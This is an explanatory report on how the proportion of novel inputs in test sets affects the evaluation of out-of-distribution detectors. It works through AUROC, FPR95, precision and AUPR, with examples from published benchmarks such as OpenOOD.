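# The share of novel inputs in tests of out-of-distribution detection

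## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is tested

A machine-learning classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes learned from examples. Its designers usually assume that inputs in use will resemble those examples, but eventually some do not. An out-of-distribution detector is an add-on that flags such inputs so that the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that also covers the related fields of anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition, dates the term to 2017. In the survey's standing example, a car whose cameras pick up something unlike anything in its training should issue a warning and hand control back to the driver.

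To test a detector, researchers run it on a mixture of ordinary and novel inputs and count its mistakes. They often make half the inputs novel, though novel inputs are usually much rarer in practice.

### Familiar and novel inputs

A classifier of road users might have six classes: person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus. If a horse steps onto the road, the classifier must still pick one of the six, so it may label the horse "rider" or "motorcycle", possibly with high confidence.

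A bus is a *familiar*, or in-distribution, input for this classifier because it comes from the distribution of inputs, or the set of classes, that the model trained on. The horse comes from outside that distribution, so it is a *novel*, or out-of-distribution, input. Most novel inputs in published tests, like the horse, belong to a class absent from training.

Tests of detectors for driving often use animals as the novel objects. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024) describes test sets whose makers digitally added 25 kinds of object to street scenes, including strollers, wheelie bins, dogs, horses, sheep and a crocodile. They added some people, cars and buses in the same way, to check that a detector reacts to an object's novelty and not to the editing.

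Whether an animal is novel to a model depends only on the model's training. Autoblog (2017) reported that Volvo's detection system could respond to moose, deer, elk and caribou but had trouble with kangaroos during tests in Australia, because an animal in mid-hop looks further away than it is. The fault lay more in judging distance than in identifying the animal, so it is related to the horse problem but is not a pure example of it.

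### From score to flag

A detector works in two steps. It first gives each input a *score*, a number that should be higher the more novel the input is. One of the oldest scores uses only the classifier's output. The classifier assigns a probability to each of its six classes, and the detector subtracts the largest probability from 1. If the largest probability for a clear picture of a bus is 0.98, the bus scores 0.02. If the probabilities for the horse are spread out and the largest is 0.55, the horse scores 0.45. Other detectors use values from inside the network. Mahalanobis++, for instance, measures how far the network's internal representation of an input is from the average representation of the nearest class, after adjusting for how widely the training examples scatter.

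The second step compares the score with a *threshold*. In the notation of *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, the detector flags an input x when S(x) ≥ λ, where S is the score and λ the threshold. With λ at 0.30, the detector flags the horse and passes the bus. If the classifier had been 97% sure that the horse was a motorcycle, the horse would have scored 0.03, and a threshold low enough to catch it would probably have caught many buses too.

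Raising the threshold λ produces fewer false alarms but more misses. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) restates a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best possible score as the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the probability of the input among novel inputs divided by its probability among familiar ones. No other score catches more novel inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The ratio does not depend on the share of novel inputs. For an ideal detector, that share matters only when the operator chooses λ by weighing the total harm from misses against the total harm from false alarms.

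Many researchers set the threshold λ using only familiar inputs. They score a batch of these inputs and place λ at the 95th percentile of the scores, so that the detector flags about 5% of familiar inputs. They then report the fraction of novel inputs that the detector flags at that threshold, which *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) abbreviates as TPR5.

### The four outcomes

Each input in a test is either novel or familiar, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass.

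| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel input** | correct detection | miss |
| **Familiar input** | false alarm | correct pass |

Four fractions come out of this table:

- The *detection rate* is the fraction of novel inputs that the detector flags: correct detections divided by everything in the top row.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the fraction of familiar inputs that it flags: false alarms divided by everything in the bottom row.
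- *Precision* is the fraction of flagged inputs that really are novel: correct detections divided by everything in the left-hand column.
- The *share of novel inputs*, written π, is the top row divided by the whole table. Equal mixing means π = 0.5.

Many papers call the cells true and false positives and negatives, which is confusing because papers differ on which group is positive. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which presented the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, counted familiar inputs as positive, while its successor a year later counted novel inputs as positive. A "false positive" is therefore a horse accepted as familiar in the older paper and a bus flagged as novel in the newer one.

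### An example detector

Suppose a detector flags 70 of every 100 novel inputs and 5 of every 100 familiar ones. Its detection rate is 0.70 and its false-alarm rate 0.05. A test of 10,000 inputs with equal mixing should give these counts, apart from sampling noise:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| **Familiar** | 250 | 4,750 | 5,000 |
| **All** | 3,750 | 6,250 | 10,000 |

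Precision is 3,500 out of 3,750, or about 93%. The detector makes 1,750 errors, 17.5% of all inputs, and 1,500 of them are misses.

The 3,500 is 10,000 × π × the detection rate, where π is the share of novel inputs. The 250 is 10,000 × (1 − π) × 0.05, where 0.05 is the false-alarm rate. The two rates describe the detector at one threshold and for one kind of novel input, but π is set by whoever assembled the test. Any figure that combines the two rows, such as precision or total error, therefore depends on both the detector and the mixture of inputs.

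These rates are invented but typical. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested detectors on image classifiers for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images, Mahalanobis++, applied to one strong classifier, missed 29% of a set of texture photographs, close to the 30% that the example detector misses.

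### Which novel inputs, and how many

A test designer must choose what novel inputs to include and how many. These two choices are easy to confuse because both affect how hard the test looks.

Researchers usually obtain novel inputs by taking another dataset and removing anything that overlaps with the training classes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, suggests that a designer with only one dataset can leave some classes out of training and use them as novel inputs in the test. Researchers also distinguish *near* from *far* novel inputs. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far. For the road-user classifier, a quad bike would be near and a page of handwriting very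 far.

The choice has a large effect. Lee and Kang report the share of novel images that Mahalanobis++ missed in each of five sets, always with 5% of familiar images flagged. The shares for two of their classifiers were as follows.

| Novel images | Grouping | Missed, ConvNeXtV2-B classifier | Missed, ResNet-50 V1 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 49% | 90% |
| NINCO | near | 25% | 75% |
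| iNaturalist | far | 1% | 49% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 9% | 46% |
| Textures | far | 29% | 6% |

In a test with 5,000 novel images, the first classifier's detector would miss about 2,460 if they came from SSB-hard but only about 60 if they came from iNaturalist. The share π is 0.5 in both cases, so the difference comes from the kind of novel image.

"Near" and "far" are rough labels, too. On the first classifier, the far set of textures was harder than NINCO, a near set, but on the second it was the easiest of the five by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues could not sort the novel sets for ImageNet by meaning, because its 1,000 classes are so varied, so they sorted them by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Calling those near sets difficult therefore nearly repeats the definition. Novel inputs that look more like the training data are not always harder to detect, either. Anthony,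 Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied classifiers of skin lesions, which are reddish, and detectors that should flag photographs with ink marks on the skin. One common detector separated images with red ink from clean ones much better than it did images with black ink, although red is closer to the colour of the lesions.

How many novel inputs to include is a separate decision from what kind to use. A designer can draw 5,000 pictures or 50 from the same folder of horses, and the horses are no harder to recognise in the smaller sample. This report is about the number of novel inputs relative to the number of familiar ones. The kind of novel input will come up again mainly as something to hold fixed, because comparing a test that used textures with one that used horses can't show the effect of π.

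### New classes and changed conditions

A classifier trained on daytime pictures may have to work at night. A car photographed in the dark still belongs to one of the classifier's classes, but the image looks unlike anything in training. Researchers call this change in how inputs look *covariate shift* and distinguish it from *semantic shift*, the arrival of new classes.

The usual convention counts only new classes as novel. *COOkeD* (2025) explains that a classifier should be able to handle a known class in unusual light, so a detector should not flag it. Zhang and colleagues agree that a blurry picture of a dog still belongs to the dog class, but their formal definition of novelty is broader. It counts a distribution as novel if practically all of it falls where the training distribution has zero probability. Read literally, that would include night-time pictures for a model trained only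 on daytime ones. The convention is based on what users want from a classifier rather than on this formal definition.

Whether a detector should flag mild changes depends on its use. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that designers of high-risk systems, such as classifiers of medical images, may prefer to reject anything that deviates from the training data. Anthony and colleagues do this when they count inked photographs as novel, even though the lesion underneath belongs to a known class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues instead that in many real uses it is better for a model to cope with mild changes than to flag them.

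Detectors can mistake altered images of known classes for novel ones. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and re-collected images of known classes to the familiar side of their ImageNet test. AUROC measures how well a detector's scores separate familiar images from novel ones, and guessing gives 50%. For the simple detector that relies on the largest class probability, AUROC on the near sets fell from 76% to 61%, because the detector gave many of the altered images novelty scores as high as those of novel images.

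The value of π depends on what counts as novel. A car's camera might record 1,000 road users in an evening: 690 familiar ones in daylight, 300 familiar ones after dark, and 10 animals. If only new classes count as novel, π is 0.01. If darkness counts as well, π is 0.31. The definition also affects scoring, since flagging a familiar car at night is a correct detection if darkness counts as novel and a false alarm if it doesn't. A published figure for the share of novel inputs is therefore hard to use without its definition of "novel". From here on, "novel" means a new class unless a source defines it otherwise.

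### The claim about equal mixing

A test with equal numbers of novel and familiar inputs gives the example detector a higher overall error rate than it would have on a road where horses are rare. The detector errs on 30% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones, so its error rate is 17.5% in the test and would be close to 5% on the road.

Whether novel inputs are rarer in use needs checking case by case. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) warns that their share may vary substantially in real settings, and that in the extreme case a whole batch may be novel. Even where novel inputs are rare, the conclusion holds only for some measures, including the example detector's total error and the errors among the inputs it lets pass. Precision moves in the opposite direction, because false alarms make up more of the flags as novel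 inputs become rarer. The 93% precision from the equal mixture therefore overstates the precision where novel inputs are rarer. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from one row of the table, so they do not depend on π, and neither does AUROC. However, some detectors adjust to the inputs they receive, and for these a change in π can alter the scores themselves.

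## How published tests set the share of novel inputs

In well-known tests from 2018 to 2023, the share of novel inputs, π, ranges from about 0.1 to 0.9. Some designers chose the value, while in other tests it follows from the number of images in the available datasets.

### Whole datasets as they come

The simplest protocol combines all the familiar test images with all the images in a novel dataset. In the ImageNet test of OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 familiar images and test the detector on one novel set at a time. SSB-hard has 49,000 images, so the share of novel inputs, π, is 49,000 / (49,000 + 45,000), or 0.52. NINCO has 5,879, which makes π 0.12. OpenOOD puts both sets in its near group and reports the average of their AUROCs as the group's headline result.

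Textures is smaller still. In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues used all 5,640 images, which gives a π of 0.11 against 45,000 familiar images. Nobody decided that textures should be rarer than the objects in SSB-hard; π is lower simply because Textures contains fewer images.

The same folder of textures can also produce quite different values of π. In the first OpenOOD test for CIFAR-10, it is mixed with 10,000 familiar images, and π is 0.36. Places365, a set of scenery photographs, has about 35,000 images after overlaps with CIFAR-10 are removed, so π is 0.78 in the same test. CIFAR-100 and MNIST (handwritten digits) each have 10,000 test images, so π is exactly 0.5. Several other popular sets also have 10,000 test images, so some of the equal mixing in this field is probably an unintended result of dataset makers choosing round numbers.

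Adding familiar inputs also changes π. Zhang and colleagues added altered images of known classes to their ImageNet test. The 10,000 corrupted images alone would have lowered π for SSB-hard from 0.52 to 0.47, and they added two other sets. The change in π can't explain the fall in their AUROC figures, because AUROC doesn't depend on π.

These novel sets remain in use. Lee and Kang tested on the same five in 2026.

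### Equal numbers or equal weights

If the novel dataset is too large, a test designer can use only part of it. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, had 10,000 familiar test images and as many as 72,000 novel ones from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Using all the images would have made π 0.88. They instead drew 10,000 of the novel images at random, which made π 0.5.

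Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define a test set as N familiar images plus N novel ones. They aim to estimate a detector's AUROC without labels for the test images. Two of their three estimators look for two clusters in the scores, and these get worse when one group is much larger than the other. A method developed on equal numbers of familiar and novel images may therefore rely on that balance.

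A designer can also leave the counts alone and put equal weights into the measure. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, report a "detection error" of this kind:

min over δ of [ 0.5 × P_in(f(x) ≤ δ) + 0.5 × P_out(f(x) > δ) ]

Here f(x) is the model's confidence in its answer, and the detector flags an input when that confidence is at or below the threshold δ. The first probability is the false-alarm rate, and the second is the fraction of novel inputs that the detector misses. The formula gives the lowest average of the two across all thresholds.

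For the example detector from the previous section, the expression in brackets equals 17.5%, the detector's total error under equal mixing, however many images of each kind the test contains. The share of novel images, π, varied a lot in DeVries and Taylor's tests. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, they had 10,000 familiar images and a pool of 48,925 novel ones, which they call "All Images", so π was 0.83. With SVHN as the familiar set and a TinyImageNet set as the novel one, they had 26,032 familiar images and 10,000 novel ones, so π was 0.28. The example detector would misclassify 26% of the images in the first test and 12% in the second.

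Their results tables also include AUPR, the area under a curve of precision against detection rate, which has no such equal weighting. For one classifier trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC is 93.2% with a novel set of 10,000 images and 94.1% with the full pool. AUPR with familiar images as the positive group falls from 94.6% to 87.6%. The pool also contains other kinds of image, but the steady AUROC suggests that most of the fall comes from the larger π. A single row of the table therefore reports AUROC at π = 0.5 and AUPR at π = 0.83.

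The weights can be unequal. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes a "normalized accuracy" for open-set recognition, a neighbouring field in which a classifier must also reject classes absent from its training data. This measure is λ times the accuracy on known classes plus 1 − λ times the accuracy on unknown ones. The survey recommends it because ordinary accuracy is very sensitive to unequal group sizes. The weight on novel inputs is 1 − λ, so choosing λ amounts to choosing π.

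### A fixed minority

Some designers make novel inputs the smaller group on purpose. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained detectors on a large auxiliary collection of outliers and tested them on other kinds of outlier. Every image and text experiment used one novel example for every five familiar ones, so π was one sixth, or about 0.17. At that ratio, a test with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as familiar inputs would have 2,000 novel ones.

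They report AUPR partly because it accounts for the frequency of anomalies, which they consider useful when anomalies are infrequent. The ratio is a test setting that they don't derive from any application. Under this ratio, novel inputs are a minority but not rare.

Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) based the share of novel inputs in *NovelCraft* on how often novel objects appeared in their data. The dataset consists of images seen by a software agent building a pogo stick in a modified version of the game Minecraft. In some episodes they placed unfamiliar objects in the world, such as a jukebox or explosives. The agent sees these objects only some of the time, and in a typical episode of this kind roughly 25% of the frames show something novel.

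The images they could score had a very different mix. A novel object that fills only a few pixels is hard to label reliably, so they kept only frames in which the object was large enough to see clearly. The test set has 890 normal images and 3,530 novel ones, so π is 0.80. For measures that depend on frequency, they gave the normal images 75% of the total weight and the novel images 25%. Each normal image therefore counts about twelve times as much as each novel one.

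With the threshold set to catch 95% of novel images, two of the five detectors also flagged every normal image. Their weighted precision was 25%, which is what a detector gets by flagging everything. Precision computed from the raw counts would have been about 80%, which would have made these detectors look effective.

However, the 25% figure covers only frames from episodes that contain a novel object. If one episode in ten contained such an object, and episodes were about equally long, the share among all frames would be 2.5%.

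### Splitting the classes

Researchers in open-set recognition usually take both known and novel inputs from one dataset, training on some of its classes and testing on all of them. If the classes are equally large, π is the fraction of classes left out of training.

Yang and colleagues include four such tests in the first OpenOOD. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests each have six known classes and four unknown ones, which gives a π of 0.4. The CIFAR-100 test has 50 known classes and 50 unknown ones, which gives 0.5. The TinyImageNet test has 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, which gives 0.9.

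In this protocol, leaving out more classes raises π but also changes the classifier. A model trained on 20 classes has learned a different task from one trained on 100, so a difference between their test results can't be attributed to π alone. Zhang and colleagues object to class splitting because it leaves fewer classes on both sides of the split and makes the problem less like real use. Their protocol keeps the training dataset whole, but dataset sizes then determine π.

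The following table gives an example of each way of setting π.

| How the test sets π | Example | Year | Familiar | Novel | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole datasets | Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet with SSB-hard | 2023 | 45,000 | 49,000 | 0.52 |
| Whole datasets | Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet with NINCO | 2023 | 45,000 | 5,879 | 0.12 |
| Sampling down to 1:1 | Szyc and colleagues, CIFAR-10 with SVHN | 2023 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.50 |
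| Equal weights in the measure | DeVries and Taylor, CIFAR-10 with "All Images" | 2018 | 10,000 | 48,925 | 0.83 by count, 0.50 in the detection error |
| Fixed minority | Hendrycks and colleagues, all experiments | 2018 | 5 parts | 1 part | 0.17 |
| Reweighted results | Feeney and colleagues, Minecraft frames | 2022 | 890 | 3,530 | 0.80 by count, 0.25 after weighting |
| Split classes | Yang and colleagues, TinyImageNet | 2022 | 20 classes | 180 classes | 0.90 |

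### What the protocols assume about rarity

Salehi and colleagues argue that each field's standard test carries an unstated assumption about how common novel inputs are.

In anomaly detection, a researcher typically picks one class of a ten-class dataset as normal, trains on it, and tests on all ten, so 90% of the test inputs are abnormal. Yet the same survey describes abnormal events as barely occurring, and says that some methods rely on their rarity to clean the training data. An industrial dataset, MVTec AD, has a similar imbalance. Its test set contains 467 normal images and 1,258 images of defective products or materials, so π is 0.73, which would be an implausibly high defect rate for a factory.

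The survey defends a high share of novel inputs for open-set recognition. A model in a self-driving car might have to recognize only people and cars, which are a small part of everything the car can encounter, so unknown objects could well outnumber known ones. This assumption is plausible when a model's classes cover only a small part of what its sensors pick up, but much less plausible when they cover nearly all of its ordinary inputs.

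According to the survey, researchers in out-of-distribution detection keep the whole familiar test set and add a random sample of novel inputs small enough to remain a minority. That description fits Outlier Exposure, which uses one novel input for every five familiar ones, and Dan Hendrycks is an author of both papers. It doesn't fit tests that use SSB-hard or Places365, where the share of novel inputs, π, is 0.52 and 0.78 respectively. Readers can't reliably infer π from the name of the field, so they have to look up the counts.

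### Why equal mixing is attractive

A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR of about π when novel inputs are the positive group. Equal mixing makes this chance level easy to recognize because it is 50%, the same as for AUROC. In the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues it is about 17%, so readers have to compare the baseline detector's AUPR of 59% on CIFAR-10 with 17% rather than 50%.

Equal mixing also prevents a detector from scoring well by never flagging anything. Such a detector is right about every familiar input and wrong about every novel one, so its accuracy is 1 − π, where π is the share of novel inputs. If 1% of inputs are novel, it is 99% accurate. Under equal mixing it is 50% accurate, the same as random guessing.

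The third advantage is statistical precision. Suppose a designer has 10,000 test images in total and wants to measure the example detector's two rates. The standard error of the detection rate d is √(d(1 − d) / n), where n is the number of novel images. For a detection rate of 70% and 5,000 novel images, it is 0.65 percentage points. The same formula with 5,000 familiar images gives 0.31 points for the false-alarm rate of 5%. At π = 0.01 the test has only 100 novel images, and the standard error of the detection rate rises to 4.6 points. The 95% interval then extends about 9 points either way, which is too wide to separate most competing detectors. The standard error of the false-alarm rate falls only slightly, to 0.22 points.

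An equal split is a sensible default, though it isn't exactly optimal here. Making about 68% of the images novel would minimise the standard error of the average of the two error rates, because an estimate of a 70% rate is noisier than an estimate of a 5% rate. But this would only reduce the standard error from 0.36 points to 0.34, and the best split depends on rates that the designer doesn't know in advance.

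This last advantage is a reason to collect equal numbers, but researchers can still report results at values of π other than 0.5. Feeney and colleagues reported results for a different mixture from the one they collected.

### Redrawing the novel sample

When novel images are sampled down to match the number of familiar ones, the result might depend on which images are drawn. Szyc and colleagues checked this by repeating the random draw of 10,000 novel images 100 times. They scored every draw with seven detection methods, in four pairings of familiar and novel datasets, and kept the trained classifiers and the familiar images fixed.

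The choice of images had little effect on AUROC, which differed by about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points between the highest and lowest of the 100 draws, depending on the method and the pairing. In the AUROC rankings listed in the supplement by Szyc and colleagues, only the bottom two methods ever changed places, in one of the four pairings. Samples of 10,000 are large, however. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so AUROC would vary roughly ten times as widely across draws of 100 novel images.

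Retraining the classifier mattered far more. Szyc and colleagues trained the same network ten times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The network's accuracy on familiar classes barely changed. But for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the AUROC of one method, which measures the distance to the nearest training examples, varied by 50 points, and its rank from first to last. Splitting the familiar data differently between training and testing also mattered. In one pairing, every method's AUROC varied by more than 10 points across ten splits. A difference of one or two points between detectors on a single trained network is therefore weak evidence that one is better, whatever the value of π.

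Szyc and colleagues kept π at 0.5 throughout their redrawing experiment, so it can't show what happens when π changes. Each draw tested a new selection of 10,000 novel images against the same 10,000 familiar ones.

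## Which measures change with the share of novel inputs

AUROC and FPR95 do not change with the share of novel inputs, π, as long as the detector stays the same, because they depend only on the scores within the novel and familiar groups. Precision and AUPR can change a great deal with π because they count novel and familiar inputs together.

### AUROC

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines AUROC as

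AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen novel input and S⁻ the score of a randomly chosen familiar one. Every comparison takes one input from each group, so the sizes of the groups never enter the formula.

Suppose three novel inputs score 0.80, 0.45 and 0.10, and four familiar inputs score 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02. The novel input has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs of one novel and one familiar input, so AUROC is 83%. With a hundred copies of each familiar input, the share of novel inputs, π, would fall from 0.43 to under 0.01. The novel input would then have the higher score in 1,000 of 1,200 pairs, so AUROC would still be 83%.

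A real test would contain different familiar inputs rather than copies, but the result holds on average if they come from the same source. The result also requires the detector to give an input the same score whatever else the test contains. Detectors that adapt during testing don't do this, so their AUROC can change with π.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three classifiers of different skill on datasets of 10,000 examples, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times, and each classifier's median AUROC was the same at all three shares. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, compared 18 measures across 156 data scenarios and found that AUROC varied least as the share of positives changed.

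### The two versions of FPR95

Researchers use the name FPR95 for two different measures. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of novel inputs, and they report the false-alarm rate, which is the fraction of familiar inputs it also flags. The graph survey sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and reports the miss rate, which is the fraction of novel inputs that also pass. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, also sets the threshold on familiar inputs.

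Neither version depends on π. In both, the threshold is a percentile of one group's scores, and the reported figure is a fraction of the other group. Doubling the number of familiar inputs changes neither the percentile nor the fraction, apart from sampling noise.

The two versions of FPR95 can still give very different numbers for one detector. The example detector from the first section misses 30% of novel inputs when it flags 5% of familiar ones, so its FPR95 is 30% by the survey's definition. The version that Hendrycks and colleagues use also depends on the shape of the score distributions. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves, that version gives 30% when the curves are equally wide and 72% when the novel scores are spread twice as widely as the familiar ones.

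Papers don't always make clear which version of FPR95 they use. *GOLD* (2025), which presents a detector for graph data, first describes FPR95 as the error rate on novel examples when 95% of familiar ones are handled correctly, and later in the same paragraph as the probability of misclassifying a familiar example as novel.

### Noise in small tests

AUROC and FPR95 don't shift systematically with π, but like the detection rate in the previous section, they become noisy when a test has few novel inputs. For a detector that guesses at random, the standard error of AUROC is √((n + m + 1) / (12nm)), where n is the number of novel inputs and m the number of familiar ones. With 5,000 of each, it is 0.6 percentage points. With 100 novel and 9,900 familiar inputs, it is 2.9 points, and adding more familiar inputs would barely reduce it. In the version of FPR95 used by Hendrycks and colleagues, the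 threshold for a test with 100 novel inputs depends on the five or so with the lowest scores.

*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) evaluates random predictions for mixtures with 1% to 99% anomalies, using 100 runs for each mixture. The average AUROC stayed near 50% throughout. At the extremes, however, the runs that scored above average exceeded it by as much as 25 points on average, so a lucky random detector could easily score 75%. One would expect a deviation of that size from a test with a single anomaly, because its rank would be random.

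A balanced test can also be too small. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images, a different task from out-of-distribution detection. One of its two test sets had 80 screenshots, 30 of them AI-generated. On that set, every model's AUROC had a 95% confidence interval that included 50%, the score expected from random guessing. The best model's AUROC was 63%, with an interval from 50% to 74%.

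### Precision

The counts for the example detector in the first section generalise to a formula. Let D be the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Of N inputs, the detector correctly flags NπD and falsely flags N(1 − π)F. Dividing the correct detections by all the flags cancels N:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

For the example detector, with D at 70% and F at 5%, 100,000 inputs give these results:

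| Share of novel inputs, π | Correct detections | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35,000 | 2,500 | 93% |
| 10% | 7,000 | 4,500 | 61% |
| 1% | 700 | 4,950 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 70 | 4,995 | 1.4% |

As the share of novel inputs, π, falls from 50% to 0.1%, the number of false alarms only doubles, but the number of correct detections falls by a factor of 500. Precision measured on an equal mix of familiar and novel inputs therefore makes the task look much easier than it is when novel inputs are rare.

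The odds that a flagged input is novel are π/(1 − π) multiplied by D/F, and D/F is 14 for the example detector. When half the inputs are novel, the detector makes 14 correct detections for every false alarm. At π = 0.01, it makes about one for every seven false alarms. Half of its flags are correct when one input in 15 is novel. To keep a precision of 93% at π = 0.01 with the same detection rate, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.05%.

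Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, consider a classifier with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40% on 20 cases. Its precision is 60% when ten of the cases are positive and 33% when five are. Its accuracy stays at 60% only because it has the same error rate on positive and negative cases. The example detector's total error does change with π, as the next section explains.

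Other measures that include precision also change. For the example detector, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, falls from 80% at π = 0.5 to 21% at π = 0.01. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between a detector's flags and the true labels, falls from 0.67 to 0.28 by Li's formula, although researchers often regard it as robust to unequal groups. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the fraction of familiar inputs that pass, is 82.5% at both shares.

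### Two examples from outside the field

Two papers from 2026 report precision for the same detectors at different shares of positives. Neither is about out-of-distribution detection, but the formula for precision applies to any detector with two outcomes.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, studied a program that looks for economic announcements in the price record of stock-index futures. The program reports an event when the price moves sharply within two minutes. They ran it on three pools of time windows and checked its output against official release dates.

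| Pool of candidate windows | Windows | Share with a real event | Flagged | Real among flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting dates | 140 | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 200 | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91% |
| Business days 6–16 of each month | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18% |

The precision of 100% is uninformative, since a pool that contains only real events can't produce a false alarm. The third pool is a better test of the formula. Huang and colleagues derived a false-alarm rate of 36% mathematically from the detection rule and took the detection rate from the pool itself. With these rates, the formula predicts a precision of 17.7%, and the measured precision was 18.3%. A user who averaged the precision in the other two pools would have expected 95.5%.

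The program also detected a smaller fraction of real events in the third pool than on the Federal Reserve dates, about 66% instead of 90%. This explains little of the fall in precision, because the formula gives a precision of only 23% for the third pool even with a detection rate of 90%.

Singh and colleagues show how a lower share of generated faces can change the choice between two detectors. On 1,000 real and 1,000 AI-generated faces, a single detector called AIDE-PROGAN and an ensemble called Quorum both reached 94.7% accuracy. Quorum caught 96.0% of the generated faces and AIDE-PROGAN caught 90.1%, but Quorum also flagged 6.6% of the real faces, compared with 0.7% for AIDE-PROGAN.

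Singh and colleagues then used the precision formula to calculate that if only 1% of images were generated, AIDE-PROGAN's precision would be 56.5% and Quorum's 12.8%. Among 100,000 images, Quorum would catch 59 more of the 1,000 generated ones than AIDE-PROGAN but raise about 5,800 more false alarms. AIDE-PROGAN is clearly the better choice if people have to check every flagged image, although the balanced test gave no reason to prefer either detector overall.

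These figures are projections from a balanced test, and AIDE-PROGAN's false-alarm rate is based on only seven false alarms. A 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.3% to 1.4%, so the detector's precision at a 1% share could be from about 39% to 76%, still well above Quorum's. A more serious problem is that the real and generated faces had different image-compression settings. Both detectors may have responded to that difference, so their rates may not carry over to other images.

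### AUPR

AUPR summarises precision over all thresholds. The graph survey calculates it as average precision:

AUPR = Σ (R_j − R_{j−1}) P_j

The calculation adds inputs in order from the highest score to the lowest. R_j is the detection rate after including all inputs down to the j-th distinct score, and P_j is the precision at that point. Each precision value therefore counts in proportion to the number of novel inputs added at that step.

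The chance level of AUPR is π. If scores are random, the inputs above any threshold are a random sample of the test, so on average a share π of them are novel. Some researchers calculate AUPR with familiar inputs as the positive group, which makes the chance level 1 − π. As novel inputs become rarer, the first version of AUPR falls and the second rises.

The table below gives both versions for the example detector, assuming the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Chance levels are in brackets.

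| | π = 50% | π = 17% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 94% (50%) | 94% (50%) | 94% (50%) |
| AUPR, novel inputs positive | 94% (50%) | 80% (17%) | 34% (1%) |
| AUPR, familiar inputs positive | 94% (50%) | 99% (83%) | 99.9% (99%) |

The detector is the same in every column, so the whole difference between an AUPR of 94% and one of 34% comes from π. A reader who saw these two figures in different papers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the first detector was far better.

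The share of anomalies varies even more widely across published datasets. Hermary and colleagues list test sets ranging from 0.19% anomalies in the UCR collection of time series to 90% in a common test built from CIFAR-10. An AUPR of 80% would be worse than guessing on the CIFAR-10 test and excellent on UCR. The chance level can even differ within one dataset, depending on whether AUPR is measured for finding defective images or defective pixels. In MVTec AD, the set of industrial photographs, 73% of the test images show a defect, but only 3.3% of the pixels belong to one.

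Adjusting AUPR for its chance level doesn't stop it from changing with π. Subtracting the chance level from the example detector's AUPR gives 44, 63 and 33 points across the three columns. Dividing AUPR by the chance level gives roughly 2, 5 and 34. Rescaling AUPR so that chance is 0 and a perfect detector is 100 gives 88, 76 and 33. Richardson and colleagues tried the same three corrections in their simulations, and none of them worked. The effect of π depends on the detector's score distributions, so no single correction suits every detector.

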